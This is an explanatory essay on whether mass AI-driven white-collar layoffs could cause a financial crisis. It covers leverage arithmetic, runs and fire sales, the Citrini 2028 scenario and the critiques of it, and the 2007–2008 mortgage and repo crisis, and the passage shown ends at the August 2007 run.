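# Could mass white-collar layoffs cause a financial crisis? Household debt, leverage and the comparison with 2008

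## Leverage, default and contagion: the terms and the question

A financial crisis is a breakdown in lending in which banks and other lenders take losses, or fear that others have, and stop funding one another and their customers. The crisis of 2007–2008 began with American mortgages. As AI systems have taken over parts of professional work, economists and investors have asked whether mass layoffs among well-paid workers could start another, and a widely read scenario set in 2028 popularized the idea. White-collar workers, meaning professional, managerial, technical and office staff, earn more than most people and tend to borrow more, especially to buy homes. If enough of them lost their jobs at about the same time, they would spend less, some would stop paying their loans, and their lenders' losses might spread to the rest of the financial system.

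The hardest step to explain is how unpaid loans lead to a financial crisis, since layoffs and unpaid loans are common but crises are rare. Much depends on who holds the loans, how much of their own money the holders have at stake, and how soon their creditors can demand repayment.

### Recessions and financial crises

The usual American definition of a recession is a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It comes from the *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body whose committee dates US recessions. A recession by this definition need not involve trouble at banks. In an ordinary recession, people lose jobs, shops sell less and lenders write off more loans than usual, but a sound business can still borrow. In a financial crisis, even a sound business may be unable to borrow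 because the lender itself is in trouble.

Large losses alone do not produce the second condition. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) compared two American busts. Between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2002, as the dot-com boom in technology shares collapsed, households lost $8.3 trillion of stock market wealth, or 46%. The recession that followed was short and mild, without major financial instability. The later fall in house prices destroyed somewhat less, nearly $7 trillion, and much of that came after the worst of the crisis. Bernanke attributes the difference to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investor shared the dot-com losses, while the mortgage losses fell on a fairly small number of heavily indebted financial firms. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through the crisis, so he is not a neutral source on its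 causes. But his comparison uses published national accounts, and it is hard to reconcile with any theory that predicts the size of a crisis from the size of the initial loss.

Bernanke separates triggers, the events that start a crisis, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that spread and enlarge the initial losses. White-collar layoffs would be a trigger, so they could cause a crisis only if vulnerabilities already existed. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sorts vulnerabilities into four groups: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding that can be withdrawn at short notice.

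Credit markets can also come under stress without a crisis. At a New York Fed (2026) symposium in April, one presentation on private credit (loans to companies from investment funds and similar vehicles instead of banks or public bond markets) described truly "systemic" trouble as a remote risk and "garden variety" stress in credit markets as a rising one. Layoffs could easily cause the milder kind, with higher losses and more expensive loans, without causing a crisis.

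### What leverage does to a loss

Leverage is assets divided by equity, which is the owner's own money. A firm with assets of 100, funded by 3.33 of equity and 96.67 of debt, has leverage of 30 to 1. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the debt doesn't change, so the whole loss comes out of equity. Equity falls to 2.33, and leverage rises to about 42 to 1. To return to 30 to 1, the firm can hold only 70 in assets, so it must sell about 29 of its remaining 99 and use the proceeds to pay off debt.

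A firm with leverage of 2 to 1 has 50 of equity and the same 100 of assets. After the same 1% loss, it has 99 of assets and 49 of equity, and it returns to 2 to 1 by selling 1 of assets. In general, a firm with leverage L that loses x must sell (L − 1) times x of assets to restore its leverage, and a fall of 1/L in the value of its assets wipes out its equity.

| Leverage | Equity per 100 of assets | Fall in assets that removes all equity | Sales needed after a 1% loss |
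|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 30 to 1 | 3.33 | 3.3% | 29 |
| 40 to 1 | 2.50 | 2.5% | 39 |

The extremes in the table are realistic. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official panel that investigated the 2007–2008 crisis, put the leverage of the five big Wall Street investment banks in 2007 as high as 40 to 1 "by one measure" (quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*). At the low end, the economist Furman (2026) reports in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that business development companies, the funds behind a large part of private credit lending, borrow roughly as much as their owners put in, which is leverage of about 2 to 1.

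The arithmetic assumes that the firm wants to return to its old leverage. It could instead let the ratio rise or ask shareholders for more money. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008), which works through the 10-to-1 case, also examines what firms actually do. Investment banks' leverage rose in booms and fell in busts, so in a bust they had to sell even more than the table shows. *Financial Intermediary Balance Sheet Management* (Adrian and Shin, 2011) gives two reasons why banks avoid raising new equity in bad times. When a bank's solvency is in doubt, new money from shareholders goes first to covering losses that existing lenders would otherwise bear. And outsiders, who cannot see how bad the assets are, will buy new shares only at a discount that the present owners don't want to accept.

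Over the whole period from 1984 to early 2010, commercial banks' leverage also rose and fell with their assets. But in the second half of 2008, while investment banks were shrinking fast, commercial banks' leverage went up, as companies that could no longer borrow in the markets drew on credit lines they had arranged earlier. So a leveraged lender does not always have to sell assets as soon as trouble starts, and much depends on how it funds itself.

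Suppose a family buys a $500,000 home with 20% down. It has $100,000 of equity and a $400,000 mortgage, so its leverage is 5 to 1. If the price falls 10%, equity halves to $50,000 and leverage rises to 9 to 1. If the price falls 20%, the equity is gone, and any further fall leaves the family in negative equity, owing more than the home would sell for.

A securities firm in that position would fail, but the family can stay in its home. An ordinary mortgage lender cannot demand early repayment because the house has lost value, and a fixed monthly payment does not change when prices fall. Adrian and Shin found that American households responded passively between 1963 and 2006: when their assets lost value, their leverage rose. The family can keep paying while its income lasts, so for most homeowners the danger is losing the pay cheque, not a fall in prices by itself. This is why layoffs are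 a concern.

A borrower who is behind on payments is delinquent. The borrower is in default after failing to pay for so long that the lender can enforce the loan, which for a mortgage usually means taking and selling the home. Even then, the lender may lose little. If the family's house still sells for $450,000, the sale covers the $400,000 loan and leaves $50,000 for costs. If it sells for $350,000, the lender loses $50,000, or 12.5% of the loan, plus legal fees and repairs.

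### Short of cash, or out of money

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. It is illiquid when its assets are worth enough to cover its debts but it cannot turn them into cash by the time a payment is due. A central bank can help a solvent but illiquid firm by lending against its assets until the panic passes. The journalist Walter Bagehot recommended this in the nineteenth century, and by Bernanke's account his advice guided the Federal Reserve in 2008. A loan does not make an insolvent firm solvent, so that firm needs new capital or a guarantee from someone else. During a crisis, it can be very hard to tell whether a firm is insolvent or only illiquid.

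Maturity mismatch makes a sound firm vulnerable in this way. A firm has a mismatch when it funds long-term assets with money that can be withdrawn soon. Banks do this as their ordinary business, taking deposits that customers may withdraw today and making loans that are repaid over decades. Many other institutions do the same under other names. The Federal Reserve describes them as promising investors their money back at short notice while putting much of it into assets that are slow to sell. Some lenders choose to avoid the mismatch. The economist Amir Sufi, in Chicago Booth Review's *If the Bank Won't Lend to You, Who Will?*, points to private credit funds with a closed-end structure, whose investors cannot pull their money out when they get nervous. Such a fund can lose its investors a great deal of money without facing a run.

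A run happens when lenders or depositors withdraw short-term money all at once because each fears being last. If a creditor expects the others to withdraw, and expects the firm to close when they do, it is sensible to withdraw first, even if the creditor thinks the firm's assets are good. Deposit insurance largely ended runs by ordinary savers, since an insured depositor gets paid either way. But it does not protect the institutions that lend large sums to financial firms for a night or a week, and Bernanke describes their withdrawals as the core of the panic in 2008.

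A firm facing a run sells what it can. If it owns loans worth 100 when held to maturity and owes 90, of which 30 is due tomorrow, it is solvent, with equity of 10. But if buyers will pay only 75 cents on the dollar at such short notice, it must sell 40 of loans to raise the 30. That leaves it with loans of 60 and debts of 60, so a shortage of cash has wiped out its equity. Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define a fire sale along these lines, as a forced sale at a dislocated price by an owner who cannot otherwise pay creditors. They explain that the price is so low because the buyers who would value the assets most highly usually have debt problems of their own at the same time.

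Forced sales also lower the price for every other holder, and highly leveraged holders may then have to sell too. How often this spiral runs its full course is less certain than textbook diagrams suggest. In 2009 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked regulators and market participants whether they had seen it in the crisis. Some had, but others said they generally had not, and there were competing explanations for the sharp price falls. The leverage table shows how much a firm must sell but not how far the price will drop, which depends on who is left to buy.

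Much of this trouble spreads from one firm to another through two financing methods. One is securitisation, in which a firm pools many loans and sells investors securities that are paid from the borrowers' payments. The securities are divided into layers, called tranches, and missed payments hit the lower tranches first. This made the lower tranches hard to sell until, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Wall Street created new securities to buy them.

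A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan, often overnight, backed by securities. The lender advances the market value of the securities minus a safety margin called the haircut. If lenders raise the haircut from 5% to 10%, a firm that funds $100 of securities this way must find another $5 in cash or start selling securities.

### The chain from layoff to crisis

Contagion is the spread of losses from those first hit to others, through shared exposures, forced sales, runs or a cut in lending. For layoffs to end in a financial crisis, four things have to happen in order:

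1. Layoffs reduce household income.
2. Lower income causes missed payments and lower spending.
3. Losses exceed the cushions of those who hold the loans.
4. Forced sales, runs or reduced lending cause further layoffs.

The chain can break at any link. A laid-off engineer who has a year's severance pay, or who finds similar work within a month, has barely lost any income, so the chain breaks at the first link. Savings or a partner's salary can break it at the second. Mass unemployment in the 2020 pandemic is evidence mostly about the first two links, and the 2007–2008 crisis is evidence mostly about the last two.

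The second link has two parts, and only one involves the banks. In the other, lower spending can cause more layoffs directly, because firms that sell less need fewer people. In the AI version of the argument, firms with squeezed profits also automate more, and the cycle repeats. This layoff–spending loop could produce a long, severe recession even if no lender failed.

At the third link, the same defaults by laid-off borrowers can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the lender's leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a lender's mortgages default and it loses 40% of the money on each, for a loss of 2% of the whole book. For a lender at 30 to 1, that is 60% of its equity, and its creditors would probably pull their money before learning how the other loans were doing. At 10 to 1 it is 20%, a terrible year, and at 2 to 1 it is 4%. A guarantee moves the loss to the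 guarantor.

The fourth link can also operate without a dramatic failure. A lender that has lost part of its equity can shrink by refusing new loans instead of selling old ones, and a company that cannot renew its credit may cut staff. According to research that the economist Quirin Fleckenstein discusses in a podcast from the French business school HEC, nonbank lenders, which take no deposits, account for much of the fall in syndicated lending (large corporate loans that several lenders make together) during financial crises, and for much of the accompanying job loss.

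## The 2028 scenario: professional layoffs that end in a mortgage crisis

The best-known account of this chain is a fictional memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published on 22 February 2026. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on a slump caused by AI. It carries the label "a scenario, not a prediction". It began with a question from co-author Alap Shah, of the firm LOTUS, who asked what would happen if the optimists were right about AI and that turned out to be bad for the economy. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic who had become the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*.

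On Monday 23 February, the first trading day afterwards, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. The evidence that the memo caused the falls is mixed, though some headlines blamed it. American Express, which Citrini singles out as a victim, fell 7.2%, and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* links the drop to research on AI job losses. The delivery company DoorDash, another of Citrini's examples, fell 6.6% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, adds IBM, down 13%, and the security firm CrowdStrike, but neither appears in the memo. Both had a more direct reason to fall, because the AI company Anthropic had just released tools that compete with their products.

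Shares in the fund managers KKR and Blackstone, which Citrini names, were already under pressure. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributes that to news that a rival, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. President Trump had also raised a new tariff to 15% over the weekend. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) attributes the day's drop to tariffs and AI competition and does not mention Citrini. The memo probably hurt some of the companies it named, but there is little evidence that it moved the whole market.

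### From software layoffs to mortgages

Citrini's scenario starts with companies that sell software to other companies. By mid-2026, AI coding tools are so good that customers can threaten to build their own programs, and suppliers have to cut prices to keep their customers. In October 2026 ServiceNow, a real company that charges for each employee who uses its software, announces that it will cut 15% of its staff. Its customers are cutting staff too, and it loses a subscription for every worker who leaves. Companies put the money they save on wages into better AI, which makes more layoffs possible.

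By early 2027, AI agents are shopping for consumers. They compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2–3%. Businesses that relied on their customers' inertia lose their margins, and the losses spread to travel, insurance, property and payments. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down existing drivers' pay. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and weekly new unemployment claims reach 487,000 in the third. Citrini assumes that losing 2% of white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%, because well-paid households do so much of it.

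Up to this point the scenario is only a severe recession. The first lenders to suffer are private credit funds, which have financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that subscription income would continue. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar. Citrini grants that the financial system should survive this, because investors in such funds have committed their money for seven to ten years and can't rush to withdraw it.

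The memo gets round this obstacle through life insurance. Large fund managers have bought life insurers, as Apollo did in reality with Athene and KKR with Global Atlantic, and have invested policyholders' retirement savings in the same kind of loan. When the loans go bad, regulators require insurers to hold more capital against them. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up, so the capital rule can force sales without a run. Some of the risk has also passed to affiliated companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses. Shares crash in November 2027. How much of this could happen to actual insurers and funds depends on their holdings and borrowing.

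The trouble reaches mortgages only at this stage. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Over the past year, home values have fallen 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. The mortgage guarantor Fannie Mae reports more early missed payments in areas with many technology and finance workers. Investors begin to doubt the whole $13 trillion mortgage market because lenders assumed that borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they took out their loans.

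Citrini says the loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the first day because lenders had given them to people who couldn't afford them, whereas in its scenario "the loans were good on day one". The borrowers have credit scores of 780, near the top of the scale, they put 20% down, and the lenders checked their incomes. Conditions change after they sign. This is a fair point about underwriting, because no check of past income can detect that a job will disappear in two years.

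But a loan that was sound when it was made also gives the lender more protection later. After San Francisco's 11% fall, the family in the earlier example would still have a home worth $445,000 against its $400,000 mortgage. If the main earner lost her job, the family could sell the home and repay the loan in full, though it would still have lost a great deal.

Even in the scenario, the mortgage crisis has not happened. Citrini writes that delinquencies remain well below 2008 levels but that the trend is dangerous. If the mortgage market cracked in the second half of 2028, Citrini would expect the total fall in shares to approach 57%, as in the last crisis. The memo gives no estimate of mortgage losses and no example of a mortgage lender failing. It therefore explains how losses on software loans would exceed lenders' cushions, the third link of the chain, but hardly explains how losses on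 home loans would do so.

### The layoff–spending loop in numbers

Citrini says the layoff–spending loop, the memo's central mechanism, has "no natural brake". To see how strong the loop could be, suppose an employer stops paying 100 in wages and keeps the money as profit.

The effect on spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. In a formal model of the loop posted in March 2026, Xupeng Chen put the propensity at 0.85 for wages. Chen cited estimates of 0.30 to 0.40 for income from capital but used 0.15 in the model, a deliberately harsh choice. The model has to be read in its earlier version, because by 1 December the same entry on the preprint server held a different paper on a different question, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026).

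The laid-off workers spend 85 less. If the company keeps the 100, the gap in spending is the full 85. If it pays the 100 out as dividends and the owners spend 35, the gap shrinks to 50. If they spend only 15, the harsher figure, the gap is 70. Something else has to fill the gap, and the table shows how much each remedy would have to supply on its own.

| Remedy | If owners spend 35 of the 100 | If owners spend 15 of the 100 |
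|---|---|---|
| Extra business investment | 50 | 70 |
| Price cuts in place of profit | 100 | 100 |
| New spending that interest-rate cuts must induce | 50 | 70 |
| Transfers to workers, financed by taxing the owners | 100 | 100 |
| Transfers to workers, financed by government borrowing | 59 | 82 |

Investment is the most obvious candidate, since the owners have saved 65 and want to use it. Citrini's example is less bleak than its conclusion. A company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the lost wages therefore go to AI suppliers, who spend some of the money on chips, power and buildings. Spending on chips made in Taiwan, though, supports jobs there.

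Price cuts give the gain to customers instead of owners. If the company passes on 50 of the 100, and its customers spend 85% of their savings from the lower price on other things, total spending recovers to 60 at the old prices and the gap is 25. How much the company passes on depends on competition. Lower prices also do little for someone with a fixed mortgage payment, because it doesn't fall when everything else gets cheaper.

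A tax-financed transfer raises spending by less than the amount transferred, because the owners would have spent part of the money anyway. Each 10 moved from owners to workers adds 5 to spending. Each 10 of borrowed money adds 8.5, which is one reason governments usually borrow in a slump. In practice the remedies would work together. Price cuts of 20, extra investment of 20 and borrowed benefits of 12 would close about 40 of the 50, leaving 10 for the central bank.

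Suppose that nothing fills the gap and businesses lose 50 of sales. If 56% of that loss falls on wages, matching labour's share of American business output in 2024, and the rest falls on profits, household spending drops by another 31.5. This would be a severe recession, but each round of losses is 63% as large as the one before, so the total fall converges on about 135.

The rounds of lost spending would stop shrinking only if weak sales made companies automate faster than they otherwise would. Each additional dollar that moves from wages to profits cuts spending by 50 cents, so every dollar of lost sales would have to move about 74 cents from wages to profits, on top of the ordinary cuts. Citrini offers no evidence for a response that strong. This calculation leaves out taxes, benefits and imports, which would dampen each round, and falling investment, which would enlarge it.

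Layoffs could also continue for a second reason, which Citrini doesn't separate from the first. AI may keep getting better and cheaper regardless of how much Americans spend, and companies may replace more people every year for that reason alone. That would be a series of separate shocks rather than a loop. It could do just as much harm, but the speed of AI adoption would then matter far more than how layoffs lead to further layoffs.

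### Chen's model of the loop

Chen's March 2026 model expresses the scenario as equations for the labour share, the part of national output that goes to workers. Two forces lower this share and a third raises it. First, AI replaces workers directly, at a rate that depends on how fast its capability grows and how far companies have adopted it. Second, displaced workers spend less, which squeezes companies and leads them to automate more. Third, new tasks that need people appear, at a low base rate that rises as AI advances, with diminishing returns.

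The economy ends up in one of three regimes, depending on how fast AI improves and how many new tasks appear. When AI improves slowly, new tasks keep up with displacement and the labour share roughly holds. At faster rates the share declines, but the decline does not reinforce itself. Above a critical rate, which is higher when more new tasks appear, the decline reinforces itself and becomes explosive. Chen simulates growth in AI capability of 5%, 20% and 40% a year. At 20%, the labour share falls substantially within a decade, but tripling the rate of new tasks makes the fall much milder.

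Chen's proof of the explosive regime is flawed as printed. Chen tests stability in the standard way, by checking whether a small disturbance dies out or grows. It dies out if a quantity called an eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. In the printed expression, stronger displacement pushes the eigenvalue towards stability, which is the opposite of what the proposition states. The only error may be one wrong sign, and that would not invalidate simulations that step the equations forward numerically. But the printed argument fails to establish the critical rate, the part of the model closest to Citrini's claim about a missing brake.

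Consumption in the model follows a simple rule:

consumption ÷ output = 0.85 × labour share + 0.15 × (1 − labour share)

In Citrini's scenario, the labour share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. By Chen's rule, consumption then falls from 54.2% of output to 47.2%, so output must grow by 15% over the four years to keep consumption level. If the propensity to consume capital income is 0.35 instead, the required growth is 9%, or about 2.1% a year. Fairly ordinary growth would then keep total consumption from shrinking, even after a historic fall in the labour share. Workers would still be much worse off, because their share of output would have fallen by almost a fifth while output grew only slightly.

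Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displacement without dramatic effects, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% figure is not a forecast, because it depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose. The strength of the demand feedback is especially uncertain, because Chen set it to match how fast labour's share of income fell in earlier periods of automation, and those falls could have happened without any feedback from weak demand.

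The step from lost income to default rests on an equally doubtful choice of "representative prime borrower", one whose debt payments take two thirds of income. Chen gives the yearly probability of default as Φ(−ln r ÷ 0.20), where r is income divided by debt payments and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this borrower r is 1.5, and the probability is 2.1%. A 20% cut in income raises it to 18.1%, and a 30% cut to 40.3%. A borrower whose payments take one third of income has an r of 3. Even if that person's income halved, r would fall only to 1.5, and the probability of default would rise only to 2.1%, the same as for Chen's borrower before any loss of income.

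According to Chen, defaults would lead to a crisis only if the income losses lasted, hit many similar borrowers at once, and left them unable to refinance or renegotiate their loans. AI could bring about the first two conditions, but the third depends on interest rates, house prices and lenders.

### The reply from Citadel Securities

*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, answered the memo two days after it appeared. Frank Flight's first objection is about speed. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Even if AI can improve itself, putting it to use in every company still takes reorganization, regulation and money. In survey data from early 2026, daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. The historical pattern is real, but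 an S-curve has a steep middle, and Flight doesn't explain why adoption during that stretch would be too slow to cause mass layoffs.

Flight also expects computing costs to slow the layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use today. That demand would push up the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people once the machine cost more than the person. The logic is sound, but in Citrini's example an AI agent at $200 a month does the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year, so the price would have to rise 75-fold to match the salary. Computing costs would limit layoffs much sooner if the agent really needs thousands of dollars of computing a month, and that probably varies a lot between jobs.

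The third objection, about income, is that automation lowers costs, so either prices fall and customers can buy more, or profits rise and the owners can spend or invest them. In Flight's view, output cannot surge while total demand collapses, because the national accounts count everything produced as consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports. A lasting slump would require fast adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power, all at the same time.

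That list is too demanding. In the worked example above, a modest shift of wages to profits is enough to produce a shortfall, and the other conditions only affect how much of it remains. The accounting point is correct but applies to only part of the scenario, what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", or output that never reaches ordinary people's pockets. The memo also describes real output shrinking by early 2027, which is consistent with the accounting identity. If customers buy less, companies produce less, and the accounts still balance with more people out of work.

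Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per head rose while wages stagnated. Higher productivity can therefore fail to raise most people's pay for a long time. But the episode does not support the idea that demand would collapse, because output kept growing and people kept buying it.

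Flight's evidence from the labour market has held up unevenly. In February, job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Bain's *Global Job Market Trends* (2026) shows that by June postings had fallen below their 2025 levels in every type of work, by 7% in engineering and by 37% in research, design and development. Bain's data are international and do not isolate American software jobs. Postings can also fall while employment holds steady.

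Flight's broader claim, that AI had left little trace in employment data, still has support. Meng and Chen, in the paper that replaced the March model, note that studies comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI often find no clear difference in employment. But this is weaker reassurance than Flight suggested, because a study can find no clear effect even if companies are turning all the time saved by AI into job cuts. In one comparison, Meng and Chen put the fall in employment under that scenario at 0.36 on their scale, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39.

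### When a central bank cannot make up the difference

Citrini argues that interest-rate cuts would not stop the loop, because cheap credit doesn't make human work scarce again. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) reach a more conditional conclusion in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a large share of their income, which rises as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so weak demand can cause unemployment.

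In the first case, the central bank holds the interest rate after inflation constant. Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Workers spend all 60, so owners' consumption and business investment must make up the other 40. Automation then raises the owners' share from 40% to 43%. In the model, owners' consumption and business investment still total 40, which is now 43% of output, so output falls to 93. Workers receive 53 of that, almost 12% less than before. At full employment, the same technology would have raised output by 10%.

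No single company has a reason to prevent this, because automating cuts its own costs and the workers it lays off are mostly other companies' customers. By the same rule, the fall in the labour share in Citrini's scenario, from 56% to 46%, would reduce output by nearly 19% if the central bank left the real interest rate unchanged.

A central bank would respond by cutting interest rates, and if it can cut them far enough, the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe becomes a boom. The first of two difficulties is inflation, which comes early. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, real wages fall through rising prices instead. The central bank then has to choose between tolerating inflation and tolerating unemployment, even though productivity is rising fast.

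The second difficulty comes later. At first, companies invest heavily in the new machines, which supports demand and even raises the interest rate required for full employment. When the investment boom fades, workers still spend little, and the required rate falls below its starting level. A central bank cannot push its rate much below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend. If full employment requires a lower rate than that, the economy is in a liquidity trap, where demand stays too weak and companies invest less, which also holds back future output.

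The trap is more likely if interest rates start low. Fornaro and Wolf's simulation starts with a safe real rate of about 0.5% and doesn't let it fall below zero. The real rate needed for full employment dips only slightly below zero. With inflation at 2%, a central bank could bring the real rate down to about minus 2% by setting its nominal rate at zero, which would be enough to escape the trap. But the simulated shock is small, with the labour share falling by only three points. A drop on Citrini's scale could use up the extra room to cut rates, especially if rates were already low or inflation had fallen.

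For such a case, Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or labour tax cuts. A subsidy that the government funds by taxing the owners makes workers cheaper to hire, which restrains prices, and gives more money to people who spend it. It helps with both problems, whereas a rate cut makes the early inflation worse. At full employment, however, the extra consumption forces the central bank to raise rates, and companies invest less.

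The slump in this model doesn't depend on defaults. Its workers have no mortgages or savings, and the model has no banks.

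## 2007–2008: how mortgage losses became a run on the financial system

In 2007–2008, banks and firms that worked like banks turned a fall in American house prices into a worldwide panic. The trouble began with subprime mortgages, loans to people who had weak credit records, no proof of income or no down payment. Lenders made about $2.5 trillion of these loans between 2001 and 2006, almost half of it in 2005 and 2006, according to *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012). Many of the later loans replaced earlier ones, so only about $1.3 trillion was outstanding in early 2007.

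A typical subprime loan was designed to be replaced after two or three years, when its fixed-rate period ended, the rate jumped, and the borrower more or less had to refinance. That was easy while house prices were rising, because the borrower had gained some equity to show a new lender. After prices peaked in 2006, refinancing became much harder. The loans had depended on rising prices more than on borrowers' salaries, which makes them very different from the loans in Citrini's scenario.

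Lenders could take this risk because they usually passed it on to investors. In 2005 and 2006, they financed about 80% of subprime mortgages by securitisation. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big Wall Street investment banks, made mortgage loans through companies it owned, then pooled the loans and sold the resulting securities. The FCIC, the official inquiry into the crisis, said this model "made money at every step". Many people have blamed the crisis on this separation between making a loan and bearing its losses. Gorton and Metrick are not convinced that the separation had to produce bad loans, and point out that bad loans alone would not explain why the trouble spread to securities unrelated to housing.

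### How risky loans became top-rated securities

The claims on a pool of mortgages worth 100 might be divided into three layers. The bottom layer of 5 takes the first losses, the middle layer of 15 takes the next, and the top layer of 80 loses nothing until the other two are gone. If the pool loses 10, the bottom layer is worthless, the middle layer loses 5 of its 15, or a third, and the top layer loses nothing.

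Banks put middle layers from many mortgage pools into a new pool, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into layers too. Suppose the lower layers make up 25% of the CDO and absorb losses first. If every mortgage pool loses 10%, every middle layer loses 33.3%, and so does the CDO. Its lower layers absorb 25 percentage points of that loss, and the remaining 8.3 fall on the top layer. Because the top layer makes up 75% of the CDO, it loses about 11% of its own value.

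| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the middle layers | Loss on the CDO's top layer | Loss on the original top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 33% | 11% | 0 |
| 15% | 67% | 56% | 0 |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Both top layers could have the highest rating, AAA. Yet as losses on the mortgages rise from 9% to 20%, the CDO's top layer goes from almost intact to worthless, while the original top layer loses nothing.

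The table assumes that every pool does equally badly. If four pools out of five lost 4% and the fifth lost 20%, the middle layers would lose only 20% on average, and the CDO's top layer would be untouched. A CDO was therefore fairly safe as long as housing trouble stayed local. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A senior claim that fails only if both bonds fail has a 1% chance of default if the two are unrelated, but 10% if they always fail together. Layering protects well against scattered misfortunes, such as divorce or illness, but much less against a shock that hits most borrowers at once. A nationwide fall in house prices was such a shock, and mass layoffs in one class of jobs could be another.

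Rating agencies had to estimate how closely defaults would move together, but they had little experience of this because they had mostly rated companies one at a time. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each rated just below investment grade, and found that 88% of such a pool could be rated AAA. Pooling the middle layers and dividing them again could create more AAA securities, but each round of layering magnifies any error in the original estimates. About 60% of the world's structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 included 30 AAA layers, 27 of which the agencies later cut to junk.

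### Why lenders wanted the securities overnight

Demand for collateral was another reason, besides the fees, for making so many AAA securities. Money market funds, pension funds and big companies held huge amounts of cash that they might need at any moment. Deposit insurance covered only a small part of it, so they lent much of the cash through repo instead of depositing it. If a borrower goes bankrupt, repo lenders are exempt from the usual delays and can sell the collateral at once. This made safe-looking bonds valuable as collateral, and there weren't enough government bonds and other top-rated debt to meet the demand.

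Furman argues that if AAA mortgage securities had not served as collateral for overnight loans, the housing bust would have caused a severe drop in homebuilding but no financial crisis. He may overstate the role of overnight loans, since other short-term debt shrank by more, but he is right that the weakness lay in short-term borrowing. Some firms were financing 30-year mortgages with loans they had to repay the next morning.

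According to Gorton and Metrick, the five big investment banks owned about $1.4 trillion of securities at the end of 2006 and had pledged 48% of them as collateral. Bear Stearns, one of the five, had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities in 2007, according to the FCIC, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Its assets were more than 33 times its equity, so a 3% fall in their value would have left it with almost no equity.

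A firm like this can get into trouble before it has lost anything. Suppose it has 100 of assets and 3 of equity, and it funds 50 of bonds through repo with no haircut. If the lenders start asking for a 10% haircut, it must find 5 in cash by the next day. Selling some of the pledged bonds hardly helps, because the proceeds go to repay the loans against them. Selling 10 of the bonds reduces the cash it needs only from 5 to 4. So it has to sell other assets, or borrow without collateral just when its usual lenders are getting nervous.

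### August 2007: the first run

The subprime market worsened steadily in the first half of 2007, with little effect on the rest of finance. Gorton and Metrick track an index of the riskier subprime securities. The extra yield investors demanded on it rose from 1.5 percentage points in January to 6.7 at the end of June and 17.4 at the end of July. Over the same months, the interest rate on three-month loans between banks stayed only about 0.08 points above the expected overnight rate. That premium, a rough measure of how much banks distrust each other, jumped to 0.40 on 9 August and reached 0.96 on 10 September.

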